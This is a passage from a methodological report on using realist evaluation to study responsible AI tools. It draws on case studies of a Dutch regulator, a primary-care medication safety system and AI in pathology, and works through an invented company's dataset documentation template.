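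Peters (2026), in *Responsible implementation of AI in government*, reviewed 24 studies and did measure agreement between coders. Two people coded a quarter of the studies, and their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Peters did not use the realist method, but also concluded that much of what governments do about responsible AI is symbolic. None of the 24 studies is among the 21 in the synthesis, so the review provides some independent support for the synthesis's general impression. It provides little support for the specific contrasts, because eight of the 24 studies mention no concrete governance measure, four mention ethics boards, only two mention impact assessments and only two mention audits.

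### Inside a Dutch regulator

Fieldwork can get closer to what people are thinking. For *Improvising Accountability* (2025), Gagua, who also led the synthesis, spent about a year and a half in a Dutch regulatory agency that uses AI to decide which places to inspect. Gagua interviewed 15 people, including data scientists, inspectors and managers, attended five meetings and read internal documents. The study covered an older inspection model and a newer one still in development. It is not a realist evaluation, and its findings are preliminary.

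One manager explained a gap in the paperwork by saying, "We thought legal was handling the risk documentation, but they assumed we had it." The gap seems to have resulted from a misunderstanding rather than an attempt to appear compliant, although missing or perfunctory documentation might have been counted as symbolic compliance in the synthesis. Giving one side clear responsibility would probably have solved the problem.

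The agency also had trouble explaining its models' results. A data scientist described building a tool with SHAP values, which estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a result, and then realising that most users did not understand them. Some colleagues used explanation tools to demonstrate compliance, while others adapted them to whoever needed the explanation. Because they all worked for the same agency, in a country with a strong reputation for responsible AI, national rules and resources can't account for this difference, but their jobs or audiences might.

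Without established procedures, teams wrote their own guidelines and kept revising them. One participant said that they sometimes "had to go with what felt right" because there was no formal process yet. Gagua sees this improvisation as a sign of resilience and practical wisdom, and doubts that more formal procedures are always the answer. The synthesis, published the same year, is much more critical of ad hoc responses, which it describes as something that measures "drifted into" when organisations failed to support them.

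The two views are compatible if improvisation has different effects in different circumstances. Experienced staff who care about the result may invent a better procedure than head office would have, while overworked staff may invent a quicker one. The ethnography doesn't show which happened at the Dutch agency, because Gagua does not report whether the improvised guidelines changed either model or made inspections fairer.

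## A medication safety system in primary care, studied with the realist method

Nobody appears to have done a full realist evaluation, with fieldwork, of a single responsible AI tool in several organisations, but health researchers have studied other software this way. *Understanding the implementation and adoption of a technological intervention to improve medication* (Jeffries, Phipps and colleagues, 2017) examined Eclipse Live, a system that searches patients' records for dangerous prescriptions.

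Eclipse checks what doctors prescribe rather than how an AI system behaves, so it is not a responsible AI tool, and the study doesn't describe it as AI. The comparison is still useful because Eclipse depends on people in much the same way. A central body offers it to organisations that run their own affairs, and it makes patients safer only if busy professionals read the results, believe them and change their decisions.

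### One system, several practices

Eclipse is a website that draws data from the records of general practices. It shows, for example, which patients are taking a risky combination of drugs or have missed a blood test they need. It has a separate login from the software that GPs (family doctors) use in consultations. A central team can search every practice at once, compare prescribing with national guidelines and send alerts.

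The study took place in one clinical commissioning group in the south of England. These groups were public bodies that planned and paid for local health care, and they supported and oversaw general practices, which were independent contractors. Every practice in the area had signed up to Eclipse, and all used the same software for their records, so differences in how much they used Eclipse could not be due to the product or the local policy.

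Between August and December 2014, the researchers interviewed three GPs and two of the commissioning group's pharmacists. They held focus groups with two GPs, four practice managers, four community pharmacists and four patients. They also spent two hours watching a pharmacist use Eclipse to review care home residents' medicines. Some people took part twice, so the evidence seems to come from 18 people. Another 14 declined, eight of them practice managers. Their main reasons were that they had no time or didn't use the system, so the study missed many of the people whose behaviour it most needed to explain.

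### How the theory changed

Jeffries and colleagues began with provisional context-mechanism-outcome configurations taken from earlier research and from informal conversations with users in this area and another in the north. The configurations concerned changes to people's work, changes to the flow of information and the goals of the system. The researchers used them to code the first transcripts and raised early findings in later focus groups. Then they identified the outcomes people described, grouped them under new themes and looked for the contexts and mechanisms that produced those outcomes.

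The final theory has three parts: whether and how people engaged with Eclipse, how the central team monitored prescribing, and how practices fitted the system into their work. Its most interesting idea is ownership, which was not among the starting topics. Several participants thought of Eclipse as the commissioning group's system, and Jeffries and colleagues concluded that this discouraged practices from using it themselves.

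They describe their starting theories only by topic, so readers can't see which predictions were wrong. *Mobile App–Supported Self-Management for Chronic Low Back Pain* (2026), a realist evaluation, prints each theory before and after testing, which makes the changes easier to see. One initial theory was that people would regain a sense of control because they could use the app whenever and wherever they liked. After the interviews, the researchers added that the app had to adapt to what each person wanted, because one participant complained that it didn't suit their lifestyle.

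### Alerts that name the patient

In one configuration from the Eclipse study, when the commissioning group designs its own alerts and forwards the results to practices (context), the alerts identify specific patients (mechanism), and GPs review those patients promptly or before any harm occurs (outcome).

For example, doctors should not prescribe metformin, a diabetes drug, to people whose kidneys filter blood too slowly. A general reminder leaves the GP to work out which patients are affected, but Eclipse can list those patients. The central team seldom used Eclipse's built-in alerts, because there were too many and nobody knew enough about the rules behind them, so the team wrote its own. A search across all the practices now took about 90 minutes, down from three or four weeks.

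The time saving is believable, because two members of the central team described the old procedure and anyone could check the new one. The evidence about GPs' reasoning is weaker. The doctor who said that named patients made an alert "a more meaningful event" was also the commissioning group's prescribing lead, and so helped run the system that sent the alerts. The doctor also reported that practices had followed one safety alert in every case and that GPs felt "virtually no negativity" about alerts they found relevant. An evaluator could check the claim about that safety alert in the records, and could test the mechanism itself by sending some practices a list of patients and others only the general warning, then comparing how many prescriptions changed.

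### GPs who did not log in

Jeffries and colleagues use the term "blocking mechanism" for whatever prevents a system from having its intended effect. In one configuration, the context is the use of information technology in general practice, the blocking mechanism is that people don't log in, and the result is a possible delay in reviewing patients. This explanation is nearly circular, because not logging in is the behaviour that needs explaining.

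In an interview, one GP said, "I don't commonly open the software full stop." Patients and paperwork already filled this doctor's working time, so Eclipse had to fit into an extra 10 or 20% that the doctor didn't have. Staff printed the alerts and put them in a tray with hundreds of other urgent papers, where an alert might wait for months. Elsewhere, GPs left Eclipse to a colleague responsible for prescribing, or waited for the central team to tell them if something was wrong.

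Lack of time plausibly explains why one doctor ignores Eclipse, but it may not explain why use differs between practices, since most GPs are probably short of time. Participants guessed that practices with their own prescribing lead used the system more. The researchers could have tested this by comparing Eclipse use in practices with and without a lead, but they reported no figures for individual practices.

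A practice can respond to Eclipse's alerts without its GPs ever logging in. In one practice, the manager received the alerts, passed them to a GP, collected the answers and updated Eclipse, and the doctors never opened it. In another, the GPs did all of this themselves, though the manager sometimes had to remind them. Measuring adoption by doctors' log-ins would have made the first practice look like a failure, even though its patients may have been reviewed just as promptly.

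### Help or surveillance

A third configuration concerns trust between the practices and the commissioning group. Where the group encourages doctors to manage safety actively (context), voluntary participation makes audits feel like support (mechanism), and practices take more interest in monitoring their prescribing (outcome). This is plausible because doctors may resent being monitored by the body in charge of local funding. However, the remark that voluntary use made the relationship less like "big-brother" again came from the prescribing lead, and people who run a monitoring system may not be the best judges of how doctors experience it.

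The group was planning to add the use of Eclipse to a scheme that paid practices for good prescribing, but the fieldwork ended before the change. Its effects could have helped show whether a sense of ownership or a lack of time matters more. If ownership matters most, payment might increase log-ins without making doctors look for patients at risk on their own initiative. If time is the main problem, the money might pay for someone to do the work.

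Community pharmacists thought the system would help them advise customers, but the commissioning group had not given them access. Plans to let them in through a patient portal had stalled over confidentiality and poor communication. The study lists "no access" as another blocking mechanism, but this is a missing resource, not a response to Eclipse. The relevant reasoning is that of whoever controlled access. One pharmacist suspected that GPs saw themselves as custodians of the patient record, but the researchers don't report asking the GPs about this.

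### Whether patients were safer

Jeffries and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure medication safety directly. Their "outcomes" are mostly things participants believed had happened or could happen. This is a pity, because Eclipse held much of the data needed to count hazardous prescriptions in each practice before and after an alert.

Two of the Eclipse study's authors had worked on PINCER, an earlier randomised trial of software that finds prescribing errors in general practice. According to the Eclipse study, the software was more effective when a pharmacist helped practices to correct the errors, partly by building good relationships with the staff. PINCER shows that the pharmacist's help made a difference, and interviews like those about Eclipse suggest why it might. A stronger evaluation would collect both kinds of evidence in the same practices.

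### Theories about AI in pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer and other diseases by examining thin slices of tissue, traditionally under a microscope. Hospitals can now scan the slides, so AI can count cells, highlight suspicious areas or pick out slides that look normal. In *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Pathology*, King, Wright and colleagues (2023) developed theories about when pathologists would use such software, to prepare for a realist evaluation.

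The researchers searched academic databases and the websites of professional bodies, and looked for anything on AI by Eric Topol, a doctor whose views on the subject are influential. They kept 101 of the 1,433 records, choosing them for relevance rather than quality because they wanted people's ideas about how AI might work, not proof that it did. They coded each document for contexts, mechanisms and outcomes.

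The documents contained plenty about benefits but very little about how pathologists would reason, so the researchers drew on general theories of technology in the workplace. According to normalization process theory, a new practice becomes routine if people understand how it differs from the old one, are involved in introducing it, can adapt their work to it and can judge whether it is worth the effort. According to another theory, clinicians accept a computer's advice only if they can see the rules behind it. King and colleagues therefore included explainable AI, meaning software that gives reasons for its output, in three of their four configurations.

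They also expected the benefits to depend on the department. Pathologists in large specialist centres can consult each other and order more tests, so AI may not improve their accuracy much but could save them work. A pathologist in a small general department has fewer colleagues to ask and might gain more from a second opinion from AI.

The next step was to interview the people these theories described. In *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted in pathology?* (King, Williams and colleagues, 2022), which came out before the review, the lead researcher presented the theories to 20 consultants and five trainees at five hospital trusts in the north of England and asked whether the theories matched their experience.

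| Task for the AI | Theory from the literature | Theory after the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Count or measure features | Pathologists trust AI with simple quantitative tasks, so they work faster and more accurately. | They use the results if they see a benefit to patients and understand what the software can do. |
| Highlight suspicious areas | Pathologists understand why the AI chose these areas and examine less of each slide, which saves time. | They examine the slide first and use the AI as a check. This improves accuracy in fields such as prostate pathology, where abnormal areas are harder to spot. |
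| Support general pathologists in smaller departments | They accept a second opinion if the AI explains it, which improves accuracy. | Help with grading disease is more useful, and they accept it if they see a benefit to patients and know the software's capabilities. |
| Screen out normal cases for specialist teams | The team understands how the AI selects cases and has fewer to review. | The team uses it in national cancer screening if it is at least as good as a pathologist and the rules on liability are clear. |

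The biggest change was that King and colleagues no longer considered explainable AI necessary. Most interviewees didn't mind not seeing how the software reached its answer, as long as someone had tested it properly. Several pointed out that experienced pathologists also struggle to explain their decisions, and that other doctors accept pathology reports without looking at the slides. A general theory about clinicians had not taken these features of pathology into account.

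Screening software will not save the expected time if pathologists insist on checking every slide it has passed as normal. They might insist because they sign the reports, and one pathologist interviewed compared relying on the AI to signing off a trainee's case without looking at it. Generalists worried that if AI took the easy cases, they would be left with a day of difficult ones.

These theories are better than the original four, but they are still predictions. None of the interviewees had used AI, and only one of the five trusts had digital pathology equipment. Their confidence that testing can replace explanation may not last once they use a real system. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of research across medicine, found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in accurate systems and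 reduced it in unreliable ones. But the effect was inconsistent, and clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Pathologists may be right that they don't need explanations to accept AI, but they may still need help noticing its mistakes.

### The missing evaluation

King and colleagues intended the interviews to lead to a realist evaluation of AI in use, but no results from one seem to have appeared. *Deep-Learning Solution Providing Molecular Marker Subtyping of Breast Cancer Whole Slide Images* (Walsh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent study in Leeds, where some of that team worked. The plan is to run AI on 400 breast cancer cases and compare its results with the pathology reports. The software runs on a separate computer and doesn't influence care. This is a sensible way to check accuracy, and pathologists had asked for local checks of this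 kind, but it can't show whether pathologists would use the results.

There also seems to be no published realist evaluation from 2025 or 2026 that follows AI into daily use in hospitals. Researchers have applied the method to simpler tools. *Implementation of the Trigger Checklist and assertive outreach to reduce drug-related harm* (2026), for example, examines why staff in an emergency department do or don't complete a checklist. Studies of medical AI often use no theory of implementation. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2025 review of AI that supports clinical decisions, found that only seven of 17 recent studies of stakeholders' views used one. Long-term evidence is also rare. Of 20 evaluations in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026), only two extended beyond the initial deployment.

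Other kinds of research suggest differences in results that a realist evaluation would have to explain. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 54 randomised trials, 74% of which pointed towards a benefit. Ten of the 14 trials of software that makes predictions or supports decisions were favourable. In the other four, the software often interrupted clinicians with an alert that they had to answer. The interruptions may explain why these systems did less well, but the trials also differed in their illnesses, hospitals and software.

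In England, a national programme that began in 2023 paid for 12 networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, to introduce AI for chest scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of the networks using 51 interviews and 57 observations. Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025) reported that contracts took between four and ten months longer than planned. Such delays hold up the software regardless of what radiologists think of it.

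David Clark, who leads computational pathology for a network of hospitals in the English East Midlands, makes a similar point about his own field. In a June 2026 talk, *Designing Digital Pathology Transformation for the AI Era*, he asked why trusts with the same funding and similar scanners had made such different progress. Three trusts had had the money since 2022 but could not start because their old laboratory systems would not connect to the new image software. Two more had been delayed three years by the same problem. Nottingham, which was fully digital, had avoided it because its laboratory already used a specimen-tracking program that could link the laboratory system to the image software.

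This is the account of one insider, Clark, who led Nottingham's project, but it is a serious alternative to explanations based on attitudes. Calling the old laboratory system part of the context, as a realist can, adds little when the staff never received anything to respond to. An evaluator who interviewed pathologists in those three trusts about their confidence in AI might collect thoughtful answers that had nothing to do with why nobody used it.

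Clark also disagrees, in effect, with the pathologists in the interview study. Nottingham had used an AI program for prostate samples for more than a year and offered its safety and validation work to the other trusts. Each repeated the work from scratch, which Clark regards as a waste. The pathologists thought that each department should test the software because this would help them trust it. Both could be partly right, since trusts might share the legal and safety paperwork and still give pathologists a few weeks to try the software on their own slides. The case for local trials would be weak if departments that skipped them used the program as readily as those that ran them.

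### What carries over to responsible AI tools

The Eclipse study suggests a hypothesis about ownership. A company's central governance team may introduce an assessment template to help product teams, while the teams see it as a way for head office to check up on them. Evaluators could ask both groups who the template is for, and see whether teams that can change the questions use the answers more. They should also find out how each team divides the work before counting users, since one person may be handling the template competently for everyone else.

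Responsible AI tools face similar practical obstacles. Someone who lacks access to the training data can't complete a datasheet, however strongly they believe in it. Evaluators should therefore check whether people were able to use a tool before asking why they chose not to.

The medical example is less helpful on outcomes because its outcomes are relatively easy to track. Eclipse can identify a patient, a dangerous drug and usually an obvious next step, and evaluators can later check in the records whether the doctor changed the prescription. National guidelines settle most disagreements about what counts as a hazard. A safer prescription is only a step towards fewer patients coming to harm, but earlier research connects the two. Jeffries and colleagues cite estimates that harm from medicines causes 8 to 12% of hospital admissions, and that about half of these are preventable.

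Few responsible AI tools come with anything similar. A fairness toolkit's measures can conflict, and there may be no guideline for choosing between them. A checklist might lead a team to drop a harmful product before it has any users. Evaluators would then have no victims to count and could not be certain that there would have been any. They could instead record intermediate results, such as a changed dataset or a postponed launch, but they would need separate evidence that these changes helped anyone.

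GPs are also in a stronger position to act than most users of responsible AI tools. They are responsible for a particular patient and can usually change a prescription without anyone's permission. A data scientist may never meet the people a model affects, and may need a manager's approval to delay it. If many GPs found no time for Eclipse despite these advantages, a well-designed alert alone is unlikely to get a data scientist to act.

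## What a realist evaluation requires of those who carry it out

Most published evaluations of responsible AI tools examine whether people can use the tool, and few examine its effects. In late 2022, Berman and colleagues listed 243 candidate tools and selected 27 for close study, to cover a range of types, makers and stages of work. Only four of the 37 publications about those 27 tools discussed effectiveness directly. Two reported on the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops. A third asserted that a guide had an impact on society because it was effective in prompting ethical discussion, and the fourth noted only that usability measures miss much of what makes a project succeed. Companies may have better unpublished evaluations, but those can't help an outsider decide which tool to adopt.

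In many of these studies, one participant works alone with the tool on a public dataset, such as American census records from 1994. In one study, researchers told participants they were their team's decision-maker and gave them a colleague's analysis to review. No manager refused them time for the review, and nobody disputed their conclusions.

The industry studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed have a similar gap. Most relied on interviews, and only three of the 161 used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and ask what they are doing.

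The UK government's *Supplementary Guide* describes realist evaluation as a cycle of four steps. Evaluators express the programme's theory in terms of context, mechanism and outcome, choose the hypotheses most worth testing, collect and analyse data on them, and use the results to refine the theory. *RAMESES II reporting standards for realist evaluations* (Wong, Westhorp and colleagues, 2016) lists 20 items, agreed by a panel of 35 experts, that a report of such a study should include. The list is hard to satisfy without doing the work to be reported, such as developing an initial theory, although it is not a manual for that work.

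### Forty teams and one template

Suppose a company gives all 40 of its AI teams the same template for documenting datasets. A year later, 18 teams (45%) use it in their ordinary work. Twenty of the 40 teams have to pass a launch review, in which a committee asks for the completed template before it lets a product go out. Sixteen of those teams (80%) use the template, compared with two (10%) of the 20 teams that have no such review.

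The figures show only that use of the template is more common where there is a launch review. The company's managers might conclude that the review makes the template work, and extend the review to everyone. They may be right, but the review is something the company does, and a mechanism would include how people reason about it, which the figures don't measure.

Teams might fill in the template because they fear the committee will block their launch. But the reviewed teams mostly build products that other engineers later maintain, while most of the unreviewed teams build internal tools and maintain them themselves. The reviewed teams might therefore use the template because it helps them hand over their work. Both explanations are plausible, since Deng and colleagues cite studies in which missing documentation made it harder to pass knowledge between teams, and others in which practitioners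 worried that documentation was becoming a compliance exercise.

The company needs to know which explanation is right. If teams fear a blocked launch, extending the review should produce more completed templates, though perhaps hasty ones. If the template mainly helps with handovers, a review would burden teams that never hand anything over, with little benefit to them.

### Writing the theory down first

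*Realist Impact Evaluation* (Westhorp, 2014), an introduction for evaluators and those who commission them, gives the simplest form of a programme theory as "If we do 'x', 'y' will happen, because…" Berman and colleagues offer a theory for dataset documentation that has the "if" and the "then": if the people who document a dataset describe its relevant characteristics, and if others read the description before choosing the dataset, then teams will train models only on suitable data. Separating the two conditions is a good start, since either could fail without the other. But the theory lacks the "because", which matters most, since it doesn't explain why a busy engineer would write the description or read it.

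The *Supplementary Guide* passes on practitioners' advice to write each configuration as a single sentence without realist jargon and to give it a nickname. Evaluators of a British programme that trained officials to use research evidence called one configuration the "eye opener". In the invented company, "ticket to launch" could be the nickname for the theory that teams complete the template because a committee can stop their product. "Note to a successor" could refer to the theory that teams write down what the next engineers will need because they expect this to save them from answering questions later.

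The same resource can also have opposing effects. Westhorp's example is free schooling, which may allow poor parents to send their children to school but also make them feel they have no right to complain about it, since they aren't paying. An evaluator who only counted enrolments would miss the second effect. The launch review could similarly increase the number of completed templates but make engineers less honest when filling them in. Engineers who know that the committee will read the template may leave out faults in the data that they would have mentioned to a colleague.

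No evaluation can test every such possibility, and Westhorp advises testing only those that bear on the decision at hand. It also helps to record when each theory was written. Berman and colleagues point to the practice of registering hypotheses publicly before an experiment, so that researchers can't adjust them to fit the results. Realists have particular reason to do this because all three parts of a configuration are open to interpretation, and an evaluator who has seen the results can find a configuration to fit almost any pattern. Evaluators can still add theories as they learn more, provided they say which ones came after the data.

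### Choosing teams that can separate the theories

A realist evaluator mainly compares configurations, within a programme or across the places that run it, as Wong and colleagues explain. Comparing people who received the programme with people who did not is secondary. All 40 teams in the invented company have the template, so the useful comparisons are among them. For example, the evaluator might find out which teams pass their data on to other engineers.

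| Teams using the template | Launch review | No launch review | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass their data to other engineers | 14 of 15 | 2 of 3 | 16 of 18 |
| Keep their own data | 2 of 5 | 0 of 17 | 2 of 22 |
| All | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 18 of 40 |

Handing over data now predicts use slightly better than the review. Of the teams that hand over data, 89% use the template, compared with 9% of those that don't. The review seemed to determine use because most reviewed teams also hand over their data. Westhorp describes a similar problem, in which a programme seems to work differently in town and country when the difference is really between farm workers and everyone else. An evaluator who recorded only where people lived could not discover this.

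The most informative teams are the eight that have either a review or a handover, but not both. Five are reviewed and keep their own data, and three are unreviewed and pass theirs on. A random sample of eight from the 40 teams would include fewer than two of these on average. Realists therefore have good reason to choose cases deliberately, but few seem to do it on theoretical grounds. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo, in *Methods in realist evaluation*, examined 166 published realist evaluations. Of the 111 that selected interviewees for a purpose, only six gave a reason based on their theory. Most chose people for their role in the programme or to get a range of views.

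Evaluators can also look for a place where a mechanism has an unusually good chance to operate. The *Supplementary Guide* describes a study of property marking, which might reduce burglary by making stolen goods harder to sell, by helping to convict thieves or by deterring them. The researcher chose three fairly isolated villages, where thieves could not easily move on to the next street. A police officer visited every house, and the scheme received a lot of local publicity. Burglaries fell, and the evidence tended to support deterrence as the explanation. The researcher then suggested that the window stickers announcing the scheme, rather than the marks themselves, might have deterred burglars.

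Such a site can show whether a mechanism exists, but it is a poor guide to how strong the mechanism will be elsewhere, for example in a city where half the households take part. In the invented company, the equivalent would be a division where everybody knows that the committee recently stopped a launch. If teams there still ignored the template, the "ticket to launch" explanation would be in serious doubt. If they used it, the evaluator would still need to look at divisions where the committee approves everything.

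Eight teams are too few to settle the matter, and they all work for the same company. Studying a second company that uses the same template, but where reviews and handovers coincide less often, would be more useful than studying another 40 teams like these.

### Outcome data that an evaluator can divide up

Westhorp explains that realist evaluators need outcomes for each person or organisation, together with the contextual features named in the theory, in a form that lets them link the two. An overall figure, such as 45% adoption on a dashboard, is of little use to them. They should arrange to collect the linked data before the programme starts if they can. An evaluator who arrives a year later can interview people about what happened, but can divide the outcomes by type of team only if somebody recorded the types.

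The edit history would be the most valuable record for the documentation template, because it shows when each team wrote each entry and the two theories predict different histories.

| Evidence | "Ticket to launch" | "Note to a successor" |
|---|---|---|
| When teams write | Mostly in the days before the review, with little afterwards | Whenever the data changes, and before somebody new takes over |
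| What they write | Full answers where the committee checks, short or copied ones elsewhere | Cleaning steps, odd values, known gaps and whom to ask, even in sections the committee ignores |
| Who opens the template later | Hardly anyone | The engineers who took over |
| If the company postpones the review | The writing moves to just before the new date | The writing keeps to the date of the handover |

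None of this evidence is conclusive on its own. If a team hands over its data in the same week as the launch, both theories predict a rush of entries, so the evaluator also needs teams that hand over their data months later. The content of the entries can mislead too, because a thorough committee might itself ask about cleaning steps and odd values. The evaluator should find out what the committee actually checks before reading the entries.

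Even a perfect edit history would show only whether teams adopted the template and how well they used it. To find out whether the template affects AI systems, the evaluator might ask an independent specialist who doesn't know which teams read the documentation to check a sample of new models for unsuitable training data. Berman and colleagues warn that the field has few agreed measures of this kind. They also list other influences on the result, such as the expertise of whoever wrote the record and whether any alternative dataset exists. A team might read a clear warning but go ahead anyway because it has no other data, in which case the template would have informed the decision without changing it.

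### Interviews in which people correct the theory

A realist interviewer explains their theory to the interviewee, whereas an ordinary research interviewer keeps quiet about any theory for fear of influencing the answers. As Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo describe it, the evaluator first acts as teacher and sets out the theory, then the interviewee becomes the teacher and says where it is right and where it needs to change. King and colleagues did something similar when they took their theories about AI to pathologists.

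Realist interviewing is rarer than one would expect. Of the 166 realist evaluations in the review, 161 used interviews, and 53 used no other method. But only 28 of the 155 that used individual interviews conducted realist ones.

People may agree with whatever the evaluator proposes, and many engineers would rather say that they write documentation to help their colleagues than admit to being afraid of a committee. The evaluator can reduce both problems by presenting the two theories as equally respectable and asking about a particular occasion. With the edit history at hand, the evaluator might ask why the team wrote 30 entries on the Tuesday before its review and none in the following four months. A few realist evaluations have also used vignettes, which are short stories about imaginary people. An engineer may speak more freely about why a made-up colleague copied answers from an old project.

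Evaluators should be careful about drawing conclusions from what interviewees don't mention. If nobody brings up the fear of a blocked launch, that fear may have no influence, or it may be too obvious or too risky to mention.

People in different positions can also correct different parts of a theory. Governance staff know what they intended, and committee members know how often they have stopped a launch. The teams can explain why they write, but only the engineers who inherit the data can tell whether what they wrote was useful. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo found that about a third of the evaluations with interviews included only people who ran or delivered the programme. In the invented company, that would mean asking only the governance staff and the committee why the engineers act as they do. The 22 teams that don't use the template need interviews as well, starting with the one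 team that has both a review and a handover and still ignores it.

A programme may change what people want, or it may simply enable them to do what they already wanted. Westhorp suggests telling these apart by measuring people's priorities before and after, which questionnaires can do better than interviews. An engineer who has always liked to leave good notes, for example, may only have needed somewhere to put them. A company that mistook this for a change in priorities would probably spend money on persuading the other engineers when it should have been giving them time.

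### From the pattern to a mechanism, and back again

Retroduction begins once the evaluator has a pattern to explain. *‘For Want of a Nail’*, a paper on developing the early theory for a realist evaluation of end-of-life care, repeats a lesson from the RAMESES project that evaluators have to explain how and why things occur together, which some earlier realist evaluations had not done adequately. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo note the related fault that many of the "mechanisms" in published evaluations are really components or activities of the programme. Calling the launch review a mechanism would be the same mistake.

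Suppose, in the same invented example, that the evaluator examines the edit histories of the 16 reviewed teams that use the template. Eleven wrote almost everything in the week before their review and then stopped. The other five kept adding to it for months. All five hand over their data, which seems to support "note to a successor", but so do nine of the 11 that stopped. The theory can't be right as it stands, because most of the teams that hand over their data don't behave as it predicts.

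According to the interviews, the five teams hand over their data to engineers in the same building, who come back with questions, while the other nine pass theirs to a central maintenance group and never hear about it again. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the writers expect to deal with the consequences of a poor record. "Handing over data" was too broad a description of the context, and the evaluator would have missed this if they had relied on the table of adoption figures.

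According to the revised theory, the review gets most teams to fill in the template because they want to launch, and some teams then keep it accurate because they expect their successors to come back to them. If so, adoption and quality of use have different causes, and a company that wants both would have to provide for both causes.

The evaluator made this revision to fit the evidence, so it needs a test on teams that played no part in producing it. The company could have the central maintenance group send its questions back to each original team for six months after a handover. If those teams still abandoned their templates after launch, the revised theory would probably be wrong. Teams that know their successors might also be more stable or better managed, and good management would then explain both the lasting relationships and the careful records.

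Westhorp also suggests checking whether the effect is absent where the mechanism is absent. If teams keep their templates accurate because they expect questions, teams that never receive any should rarely keep theirs accurate. A few exceptions would not disprove the theory, but those teams would be worth visiting.

### A mentoring scheme that borrows from the method

An article published in the journal *Evaluation* in December 2025 applies realist ideas to responsible AI in 12 organisations that received mentoring as they introduced AI systems. The researchers interviewed 18 people, observed 96 hours of mentoring and studied four of the organisations in depth. They combined realist evaluation with developmental evaluation, which changes its criteria as a programme evolves, and empowerment evaluation, which helps participants assess their own work. They say they drew on all three approaches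 without applying any in full.

The researchers took from realist evaluation the question of why the same approach works differently in different places, and the practice of answering it with configurations. In six organisations with strong hierarchies, new ways of assessing AI took hold when senior leaders endorsed them and met resistance when technical staff introduced them without formal approval. This finding is useful, and other researchers could test it. But the article names top-down authority as the mechanism, which describes how the organisation makes decisions and doesn't explain why staff responded as they did. They may have trusted their leaders' judgement, feared for their jobs or been waiting for someone to approve the hours.

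In another configuration, four organisations with collaborative cultures developed their methods by consensus, which took longer but won more support. In a third, five organisations with few resources devised lighter methods of their own. The three groups add up to 15, but there were only 12 organisations, so some must belong to more than one. The article doesn't explain which mechanism prevails in an organisation that is both hierarchical and short of resources, which a realist would particularly want to know.

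The article presents these configurations as results and doesn't set out earlier versions that the interviews had tested. Their outcomes mostly concern how organisations came to assess AI, with little on whether the AI systems improved. The organisations had joined a voluntary scheme, so they were probably more committed than most, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also built four software tools for assessing AI and observed how organisations responded to them. The article therefore shows that realist vocabulary can be useful in this field, but it is not a realist evaluation of a responsible AI tool.

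### Access and confidentiality

The procedure depends on a company letting an evaluator see its edit histories, talk to its engineers and compare its teams. Few outsiders get such access. Deng and colleagues call access to frontline practitioners a significant constraint and suggest that researchers might embed themselves in an organisation's work, as Nahar and colleagues did.

When access is difficult, evaluators tend to recruit people they know or people their contacts recommend. Berman and colleagues warn that such participants may care much more about responsible AI than the tool's intended users do, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. In the invented company, an evaluator who asked for volunteers might well hear from the two enthusiastic teams that use the template without a review, and from none of the 18 that don't.

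Data on individual teams is hard to keep confidential. Removing names does not protect a group of two or three teams, because everyone in the company can work out who they are. An engineer who admits to copying answers from an old project could get into trouble with the committee that approved them. Combining the small groups before publishing would hide the contrasts on which the explanation depends. It would be better to agree before the first interview who may see the transcripts, and to give managers less detailed results than an independent reviewer receives.

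The company may also stop the evaluator from publishing. According to Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo, many realist evaluations remain unpublished because the evaluators ran out of time or because of the commissioner's contract. Deng and colleagues similarly write that companies that pay outsiders to examine their AI choose what to have assessed and control the terms. If companies are more willing to publish good results than bad ones, published evaluations will make these tools look more successful than they are. A sensible contract would let the company remove trade secrets and personal details, but not conclusions.

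### Evaluators who built the tool

The people who evaluate a responsible AI tool are often the people who made it. Berman and colleagues found three publications in which developers reported their own experience of using their tool, and several others in which the same people developed and tested a tool in turn. Fifteen of the 27 tools came from industry. Berman and colleagues all worked for an industry research institution, and they disclose that several of them had helped to develop AI tools and guides.

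Developers know better than anyone how the tool is supposed to work, so an evaluator should interview them first. Unexpectedly, they may also be biased against their own design. Berman and colleagues report that when participants misused a tool, evaluators were inclined to blame its design rather than the training or support people had received. This bias leads developers towards faults they can correct in the next version and away from problems that a new version won't solve, such as engineers filling in a template badly because nobody reads it.

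Wong and colleagues ask evaluators to state who paid for the study, what part the funder played and any conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't change how an engineer answers questions from the person who invented the template. Someone else should therefore conduct the interviews, and a person who doubts the tool should write at least one of the rival theories.

### Who decides what counts as success

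In the invented company, the head of governance might measure success by the number of completed templates, while an engineer might measure it by how many questions no longer arrive by email. The people whose records make up the dataset have a different interest, because they could suffer if a team uses the data for a purpose it doesn't suit. Under the governance team's definition, all 11 teams that rushed their entries would count as successes.

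Berman and colleagues argue that people affected by an AI system should have a say in what makes a tool effective, and perhaps in designing the evaluation, although they admit that nobody has worked out quite how. Realist evaluation can show for whom a tool works, but somebody must first decide what "works" means. Realist evaluators also look for unintended outcomes, which offers some protection against too narrow a definition, but only if they speak to people outside the company.

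Relying on a single measure is risky. Berman and colleagues cite critics of "learning outcomes" in education, who argue that such measures can end up measuring how well students take tests. Similarly, teams will probably complete more templates once they know the company is counting them.

### Cost, and tools that change during the study

A full realist evaluation needs people who can analyse records, conduct unusual interviews and think carefully about causes, and who are available long enough to revise a theory and test it again. The *Supplementary Guide* advises against the method when the money or staff aren't available, when a programme is simple enough to work the same way for everyone, or when the only question is the programme's average effect. A company deciding whether to renew a cheap software licence, for example, doesn't need a realist evaluation.

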